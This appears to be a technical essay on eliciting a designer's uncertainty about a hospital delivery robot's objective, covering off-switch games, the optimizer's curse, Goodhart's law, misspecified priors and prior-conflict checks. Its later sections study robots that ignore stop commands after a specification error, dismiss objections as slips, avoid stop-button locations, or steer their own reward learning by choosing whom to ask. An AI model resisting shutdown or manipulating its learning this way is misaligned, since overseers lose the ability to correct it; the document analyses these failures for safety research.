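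The result depends heavily on the person being right. If people stopped the robot at random, regardless of the plan's value, waiting would never beat the robot's best alternative. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for a person who might make a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the person is only roughly rational, the robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain.

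If the nurse gave the wrong verdict 38% of the time, the hospital robot would do just as well to take the detour without proposing anything. When the robot is confident, a smaller error rate is enough to cancel the benefit of asking. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has 40.5. By this calculation, the assistant would do better to book without asking if it had more than about a 1.2% chance of mishearing yes as no or no as yes.

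Neth concludes that a robot can have an incentive to learn from a person's answers without having one to defer to them, because learning lets it discount a doubtful answer, while deferring requires it to obey. The incentive to defer is also weakest when a plan looks very good to the robot, which may be only because its beliefs are wrong. A hospital would therefore be unwise to rely on this incentive for its emergency stop. A switch that physically cuts power to the wheels works whatever the robot believes, provided the robot can't disable it.

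People can also correct a robot through ordinary actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. If the robot treats each block she places as a deliberate signal, a single block can reveal which shape she wants. This works only if she is highly rational and has a separate signal for each goal that she can send without giving anything up. Some actions may not be meant as signals at all, such as when a nurse steps aside for a robot just to get out of its way.

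### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Every method so far takes the distribution as given, but a planner that compares many options tends to pick one whose value the distribution overstates. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

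Picking any of three equally good options does no harm. But suppose the robot has a familiar route with a penalty of 8 points and ten unfamiliar routes, each with a hazard whose true penalty is 10. The designer's estimates of these penalties are right on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 5.4, and the robot will take an unfamiliar route about 95% of the time and lose 2 points each time. With only one unfamiliar route, it would make this mistake 25% of the time. A planner that searches more routes is therefore more likely to find one whose hazard the designer underestimated.

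The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what is normal for estimates of its kind. If such hazards cost 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the corrected estimate is

10 + [2² / (2² + 3²)] × (estimate − 10)

An estimate of 5.4 becomes 8.6, and the robot stays on the familiar route. But if the designer is overconfident and the analyst believes her errors have a standard deviation of only 1, the same estimate becomes 6.3 and the robot takes the unfamiliar route. So overconfidence in the interview also weakens the protection against the optimiser's curse.

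*AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, reaches the same conclusion more generally. If an agent's beliefs correctly describe the errors in its objective, maximising the expected true value removes the systematic disappointment. But if the beliefs are only approximate, the agent is again optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true value, and the disappointment returns. In one simulation, where some options had much larger errors than others, the options with the highest apparent value were worth little more than an average option, and those with moderately high apparent value were worth more.

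### Whether stating the uncertainty is enough

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Armstrong (2018), in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, argues that ordinary expected-value maximisation can cope with this if the objective includes everything the designer knows about her own uncertainty. In his example, an agent divides 1,000 units among 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns for each. People care about 105 of the variables. The agent knows five of these, and knows that the remaining 100 are somewhere among the other 1,000 variables. If it considers only the known five, it puts all its units into them. If it maximises the expected average of all 105, it also puts some units into the other 1,000, although it almost ignores those that take many units to raise.

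Armstrong then supposes that people's lives go only as well as the worst of the 105 variables. An agent that maximises the expected value of that minimum spreads its effort much more evenly. Once about 40 of the variables take a lot of effort to raise, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent has to look after them all. It behaves cautiously because, under this objective, losing any one important thing would be terrible.

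Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replies that a mixture of imperfect objectives is just another imperfect objective. Even if the mixture includes the true objective, the agent may sacrifice it completely when its weight is below one half, because the weights only determine how the agent trades the objectives off against each other. Suppose the designer gives 40% probability to the view that a shortcut through an isolation ward loses 10 points, and 60% to the view that it gains 8. The expected gain is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.8 points, so the robot takes the shortcut on every trip, rather than on 60% of them.

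Armstrong replies in the comments that this happens only if the true objective is roughly linear. If the objective drops steeply when something essential is lost, the agent won't trade it away for small gains elsewhere. That works for his example, but the hospital robot's reward is linear, so Demski's objection fully applies. The designer would have to add a steep drop herself, perhaps as a very large penalty for entering an isolation ward, and the interviewer would have to ask her where such limits lie.

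Demski and Armstrong agree on more than their exchange suggests. Demski accepts that well-calibrated beliefs largely fix the ordinary optimiser's curse, but not failures in extreme situations that nobody has been able to check. Armstrong accepts that the agent needs a list of everything people might care about, and wrote in 2021 that Goodhart's problem always remains if a key variable is missing. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete account of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. For the hospital robot, this means that reserving 30% of the probability for "something not on the list" won't change a route chosen by expected reward, because the robot has no feature to attach that probability to.

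Even correct averaging is not enough to make very capable agents safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that specifying a safe goal takes an impractical amount of information, even when the objective equals the average true reward given everything the designer has communicated. The proof assumes that the objective is fixed before the agent learns about its environment, and that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or about any outside a group of similar ones. A delivery robot that chooses among a few corridors is far from this case, since two weights and a short list of routes leave much less room for extreme plans.

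The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, even a little information from the designer can be useful if the agent optimises weakly enough, staying close to a default behaviour. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the strength of optimisation according to how reliable the objective is. The agent could do this with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one. The hospital robot could choose at random from the better half of the routes that porters already use. This would make it much less likely to exploit an error in the designer's distribution, but it would never find a better route than those the porters know.

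## Learning from a prior that may be wrong

Once the hospital robot is at work, more evidence comes in about x, the number of minutes of delay worth accepting to avoid one close pass. This evidence includes the designer's judgments of more recordings and whether nurses complain. If the interview produced a poor distribution, the evidence should gradually correct it. How quickly it does so depends mostly on how narrow the prior was, and some priors are never corrected.

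### How far five observations move the robot

Suppose the true x is 20, and two engineers each install a prior with a median of 5. One uses the lognormal curve fitted to the designer's quartiles, where the logarithm of x has a standard deviation σ of 1.03. The other trusts the designer's experience and uses a σ of 0.25, which gives an 80% range of only 3.6 to 6.9. Each observation is a noisy measurement of the logarithm of x, with a standard deviation of 1, and the observations average to the truth. After n observations, the median is given by

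ln(median) = (1 − k) × ln 5 + k × ln 20, where k = n / (n + 1/σ²)

The prior therefore has the same weight as 1/σ² observations, which is about one for the wide curve and 16 for the narrow one. The last column of the table shows what happens if an engineer cuts the wide curve off at 10, perhaps because a settings slider stops there.

| Observations | Median, σ = 1.03 | Median, σ = 0.25 | Median, σ = 1.03, nothing above 10 |
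|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 18.8 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| 85 | 19.7 | 16 | 9.9 |

The robot with the narrow prior needs about 85 observations to reach an estimate of 16, which the other robot reached after five. If each observation takes four choices between recordings, it needs 340 choices instead of 20. After five observations, it still assigns a probability of less than one in a million to x being 20 or more, although its evidence points exactly to 20. A 15-minute detour is worth taking if x is 20, and a robot that plans with its average for x will take the detour after two observations with the wide prior but only after 60 with the narrow one.

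A narrow prior helps when it is right. If the true x were 5, noise in the first five observations would typically throw the wide prior's median off by a factor of 1.46 and the narrow prior's by only 1.11. After five observations, the narrow prior gives the better estimate on average if the true x is between about 3 and 8. But the designer's curve gives that range a probability of only 36%, so according to that curve, an engineer who narrows it will probably make the robot's estimates worse.

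A flat prior isn't neutral either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that a uniform prior over reward functions gives unequal weight to different behaviors. For example, a uniform prior on x from 0 to 100 gives a 92% probability that an 8-minute detour is better than a close pass. A prior that gave the two routes equal chances of being better would have to change with the length of the detour.

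### Values the prior rules out

The robot whose prior stops at 10 learns quickly at first, then gets stuck as accumulating evidence makes it almost certain that x is just below 10. It will never accept a 12-minute detour, and its growing confidence will make it less likely to ask anyone. Someone who looked only at its narrow posterior might think it had learned well.

One simple remedy from statistics is the robust mixture prior. Penn describes it as a combination of the informative prior and a vague one, with the vague one given 20% of the weight in his example. Suppose the second engineer mixes 80% of the narrow prior with 20% of the wide one. After five observations that average 20, the wide prior's share rises from 20% to 67%, and the median is about 12 instead of 7. After ten such observations, the wide prior's share is 94%. If the observations average 5 instead, its share drops to 10%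 after the first five, so the engineer keeps most of the benefit of the narrow prior.

The mixture works because it assigns a realistic probability to the interview having gone badly. The interviewer could base that probability on the designer's answers to seed questions. If the designer did badly on them, the vague part of the mixture should get more weight.

### A robot that chooses its own evidence

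So far, the robot's actions have not affected which observations it receives. But if it learns about x from people's reactions to close passes, its beliefs also affect what it sees. A robot whose prior puts x much too high will take every detour and never find out that people hardly mind being passed, so its excessive caution can last indefinitely. If its prior puts x too low, it will pass people often and hear their complaints, which tends to correct the error, but only after patients have been bothered. Verdicts on recordings avoid both problems because the designer can judge routes that the robot would never choose.

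Researchers have studied this mostly through Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed how its losses depend on p, the prior probability of the true hypothesis. In the special case they studied, the worst-case total loss over T rounds grows in proportion to

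√(T/p) for a poor prior and √((1 − p) × T) for a good one

Lowering p from 25% to 1% therefore makes the worst case five times as bad.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) has an example where the learner's losses never shrink. Safe options succeed half the time, and one of the risky options may succeed three quarters of the time. The learner's prior gives each risky option a 1/T² probability of being that good, where T is the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, this is one in a million, and the chance that the learner ever tries a particular risky option is about one in a thousand. It will almost certainly keep choosing safe options, even if a risky one is better.

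Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) proved a more reassuring result in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. A learner with the wrong prior collects at most about H² × ε less reward than one with the right prior, where H is the number of rounds and ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. The bound is useful when the priors are close, but for the two curves in the hospital example, ε is 0.59. If the robot can lose at most 1 point per delivery, the bound after two deliveries is about 2.4 points, which is more than the 2 points it could possibly lose. These results also assume that the learner's list of hypotheses is sound. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the behaviour of Thompson sampling as poorly understood when the learner's model is wrong in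 other ways.

### Confident about some features, open about others

A prior can be narrow for some weights and wide for others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu build such a prior from how a person taught a robot arm. Someone who shows the arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. A robot that treats every part of these demonstrations as deliberate becomes confident about the weight on distance from people, which the teacher gave little thought to.

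Their method sorts the features into three groups and then edits the distribution learned from the demonstrations.

1. For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
2. For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations showed and makes the prior flat.
3. For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, it concentrates the weight near zero.

The robot then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements, selecting the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Its questions focus on the neglected features because those are the only ones it is uncertain about.

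In simulations of two tasks, the robot's preferred movements had a true reward averaging 13.0% higher than with the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only pushed the irrelevant weights towards zero gained less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

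Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task under every condition. The informed prior clearly improved the learned reward, as did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about. The two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the experimenters told participants the task's objectives and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore shows that such a prior helps when that list is correct and the person knows what she wants.

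When the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it reset that weight to an average of zero, and the robot lagged until new answers replaced the information it had discarded. The opposite mistake, classing a neglected feature as well taught, is probably worse, because the robot would keep a confident, wrong weight and ask few questions about it, as with the narrow prior on x.

The explanations also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, a robot that always directed attention to that feature improved quickly and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the feature she had been told to focus on. For the hospital robot, x measures the balance between delay and close passes, so the designer has to consider both.

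An interviewer could ask the designer for the sorting that this method infers. The designer can say that she has thought carefully about delay and very little about noise. Her statement may be right where a statistical pattern in her demonstrations is misleading, but no one has compared the two approaches.

### Strong rules that turn out to be mistaken

Some parts of an objective look so obvious that a designer may want to make them permanent, for example by forbidding the robot ever to enter an isolation ward. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, calculate the gain from such a rule when it is right and the loss when it is wrong.

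In one model, many copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and observing a rule. Each time, the environment rewards one choice, and the copies that made the other disappear. The agent estimates how often the task is rewarded, starting from a prior made of imaginary past cases. A prior with 10,000 imaginary cases in favour of the rule hardly changes with new evidence, and a prohibition is equivalent to a prior with infinitely many such cases.

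The table covers 139 encounters with the same kind of situation. People never reward breaking the rule if it is right, and reward breaking it 5% of the time if it is mistaken.

| Prior | Expected violations by one agent if the rule is right | Chance that a group of 100 copies survives if the rule is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| One imaginary case each way | 4.5 | 92% |
| 100 cases for the rule, one against | 0.87 | 31% |
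| 10,000 cases for the rule, one against | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| 99% sure the rule has no exceptions, otherwise no opinion | 0.010 | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

The priors that protect best when the designer is right do nearly as badly as a prohibition when she is wrong. An agent whose prior is worth 10,000 imaginary cases still puts the rate of exceptions below half a per cent after seeing 1,000 real cases, 50 of them exceptions. An agent whose prior gives the absolute rule a 99% probability learns much faster, because a single exception disproves the rule. It usually fails in the table only because all 100 copies are still obeying the rule when the first exception comes, and the model then removes them all.

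Brennan and colleagues show that strict obedience can be best even when a rule has occasional exceptions, if agents that refuse a rewarded task can keep some of their copies. The hospital meets this condition because it wouldn't scrap its robots for refusing one delivery to the isolation ward. An agent in this situation can obey completely until the evidence for exceptions passes a threshold. Here, a rule that the designer can lift after reviewing exceptions seems better than an unbreakable rule or a large penalty. But if one violation could kill someone, the prohibition's zero in the table matters more than anything the robot might learn.

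### When the model of the designer is wrong

A good prior doesn't help much if the robot misreads the evidence. Suppose the engineer asks the designer to state trade-offs in minutes, and this format halves her answers, so the observations average 10 instead of 20. With enough observations, the robot's estimate will settle on 10 under any prior that allows that value. Even with a narrow prior centred on the true value of 20, with a σ of 0.25, the estimate would fall to about 11 after 85 observations. Collecting more observations therefore makes an error in the observation model more damaging, even though it reduces the effect of an error in the prior.

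The damage from small errors in the model of a person depends on the kind of error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan built their worst case around a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes, except for the actions in the robot's data, a coincidence they consider unlikely. They then assumed that behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, which means roughly that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises does not become attractive again as the reward rises further. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person.

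They tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and with 10 real people steering a simulated Moon lander. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model became more like these players, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. None of these tests used a prior over rewards, so they don't show how much a good prior would have helped.

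Later work has not settled the matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. But in a narrower setting, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong level of randomness in an expert's behaviour only multiplies the reward by a constant, and that the reward learned from a slightly mistaken expert works about as well in new environments as the expert does.

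Rescaling the reward leaves x unchanged, but when the robot also has a prior, the assumed noise still affects how fast it learns. Assuming that each observation has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 makes each one count four times as much. After five observations, the narrow prior's median is then about 11 instead of 7. Overstating or understating the designer's reliability thus has the same effect on the median as widening or narrowing the prior, so an engineer who guesses the noise can undo the work of carefully eliciting σ.

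Horter and colleagues adjust the assumed reliability for each answer, whereas some earlier methods fitted one reliability level for each type of feedback. This should slow the harm from biased answers but can't reverse it. If all the designer's answers are half of what they should be, a robot that gives them less weight will still end up at half the correct value, only later. The interviewer has a better chance of finding such a bias by asking about the same trade-off in two formats.

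### Ignoring the stop button

In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a person because her decision gives it information about its plan. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in the robot's specification removes this incentive. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and an action worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which causes the robot to believe that the second action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so no instruction can change the faulty robot's choice.

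The two mistakes coincide in 5% of cases, when the sign is wrong and the human would lose 50 points. These cases alone lower the overall average by 2.5 points, more than the game can ever yield. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Carey notes that a mistaken prior could easily cause the same problem, though he doesn't work through that case. Suppose the hospital robot announces that it will take the corridor rather than a 15-minute detour, and a nurse objects. If its prior stops at 10, every x it considers possible favours the corridor, so it will treat any number of objections as slips. With the narrow prior (a σ of 0.25), the chance that x is above 15 starts at about 1 in 180,000. If the robot assumes that objections are independent and right 90% of the time, it needs six of them before it thinks x is probably above 15, and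 patients would have reason to complain long before the sixth.

Hard-coding the robot to stop when told restored a positive score in Carey's example, but this failed if the robot could avoid the places where people could press the stop button. Rewarding the robot for shutting down made it shut down even when nothing was wrong. Carey recommends relying on one small, verified component rather than on the entire prior being correct.

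*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee the desired response to shutdown across all the environments it considers. It therefore uses separate reward functions for safety and ranks them strictly above the task reward. In the hospital, the robot would put obeying a stop command first whatever it believed about x, so this behaviour wouldn't require a correct distribution over x. The safety reward functions would still have to be right.

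### Learning that the robot can steer

A robot that learns while it works may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child adopts the reward function for whichever career the parent names. Becoming a banker earns 10 points under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor earns 1 point under the doctor reward function. The child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother because her answer lets it earn more points.

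They trained simulated agents on a small grid version of this story, where the agent loses 0.1 points per step. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it expected to score 4.9 points by collecting the banker's money. It scored −0.1 when judged by what the parents wanted. In another version, the agent already knew that its mother would say "banker", but still walked over to ask her because only her spoken answer counted.

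The hospital could build the same fault into its robot. Suppose the robot adopts the x of whoever it asks, and can predict that the pharmacist will say 5 and the nurse 80. When the only choice is between a close pass and an 8-minute detour, its best option loses 5 points under the pharmacist's x and 8 under the nurse's, so it scores better by asking the pharmacist.

Proper Bayesian learning prevents this. If the robot has a fixed prior and correctly predicts how each person would answer for each possible x, it cannot expect any question to shift its average belief in a particular direction. It already expects a low number from the pharmacist, so hearing one doesn't change its belief. The problem arises when the robot can predict an answer but its learning rule still treats that answer as new information. As a general fix, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the target as what a person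 would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default course. The agent can then still influence the actual answer, but gains nothing by doing so.

They also warn that a learning process is almost certainly open to steering if people can modify it while it runs. The hospital will want that ability to correct a bad prior. It could reduce the risk by letting engineers change the prior only between shifts, based on verdicts that the robot had no part in collecting.

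### Warning signs

An analyst can often detect a bad prior long before learning has corrected it. Prior-data conflict means that the evidence would be surprising if the prior were right. Penn measures it by dividing the distance between the evidence and the prior by their combined spread:

z = (average of the evidence − average of the prior) / √(σ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the evidence, and all quantities in the hospital example are on the logarithmic scale. After five observations, s² is 1/5. The narrow prior gives a z of 2.7, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. For the wide prior, z is 1.2 and the chance is 22%. With the usual 5% threshold, the narrow prior fails the check after only three observations, long before the 85 needed to get close to the truth.

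Penn's software reports five measures of conflict, but he points out that they all depend on the same distance and spreads, so agreement between them adds no evidence. He also says that such checks usually have too little data for a firm verdict. Passing a check may therefore mean only that the prior is wide or the evidence is weak. Failing one doesn't show what is wrong, because biased answers produce the same gap as a bad prior. The analyst should go back to the designer before changing either. Widening the prior until the conflict disappears uses the same observations twice.

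Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors. With σ set to 0.25, 0.5 and 1.03, the average x after five observations is 7.1, 11.4 and 17.5. A robot choosing whether to make a 10-minute detour would take the corridor in the first case and the detour in the other two, so the decision still depends on the prior. After 85 observations, the averages are 16.1, 18.9 and 19.8, and the robot takes the detour in all three cases. This check can't detect bias in the evidence or an error that all the priors share, such as a limit at 10.

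If the prior's limit on x is too tight, the posterior concentrates near that limit. When a robot estimates x at 9.9 and its prior stops at 10, someone should raise the limit and recompute the posterior. Choices that no value of x can explain are a sign of a missing feature, such as noise, and *Asking Smarter Questions* cites earlier methods that let a robot flag them.

### No test of the whole procedure yet

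No published study appears to have used a formal protocol to elicit a designer's distribution over her own objective, trained a system using it, and checked whether the system served her better. Several studies have done some of these steps.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a system that asks a user whether a particular reward is above some amount. An interviewer can pose each question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. The answers narrow the limits on each reward, and the system picks the policy whose worst possible loss within those limits is smallest. It asks first about the rewards that matter most to its current plan. But the system assigns no probabilities to the values within those limits, and one wrong answer can exclude the true reward, as in Shi and Knox's procedure.

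*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method that learns a reward function from comparisons between imagined runs, so the designer doesn't need a working simulator. One version keeps a collection of candidate models to represent uncertainty while it gathers answers, then fits a single set of weights and discards the candidates. In the experiments, the answers came from either a known reward function or a language model, so the results don't show how well people can answer these comparisons.

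*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses a prior over rewards to train a learner's behaviour. In its example, an expert who knows where a treasure is walks straight to it, so a learner that copies her never learns to listen for a tiger first. The learner's prior for an unknown reward determines how long it spends listening and how often it reaches the treasure. The researchers set the limits of that prior at −100 and 10 and call them arbitrary. An interviewer could elicit such limits from a designer, and the experiment shows that they can change what the trained system does.

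The user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* would be a good model for a direct test, because each participant taught the robot with both kinds of prior. An experimenter could interview people who run delivery robots and train three robots for each participant, one from the elicited distribution, one from the number the participant wrote, and one from a vague prior. Some weeks later, each participant would judge recordings of all three without knowing which was which.

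The timing of the comparison would matter a great deal, because the elicited prior has its best chance of helping before the first observation. Suppose the vague prior has the same median of 5 and a σ of 3. After five observations, its median is typically off by a factor of 1.55. The designer's curve is typically off by a factor of 1.46 if the true x is 5 and 1.55 if it is 20. An experimenter who first compared the robots then would need a very large sample to find any difference.
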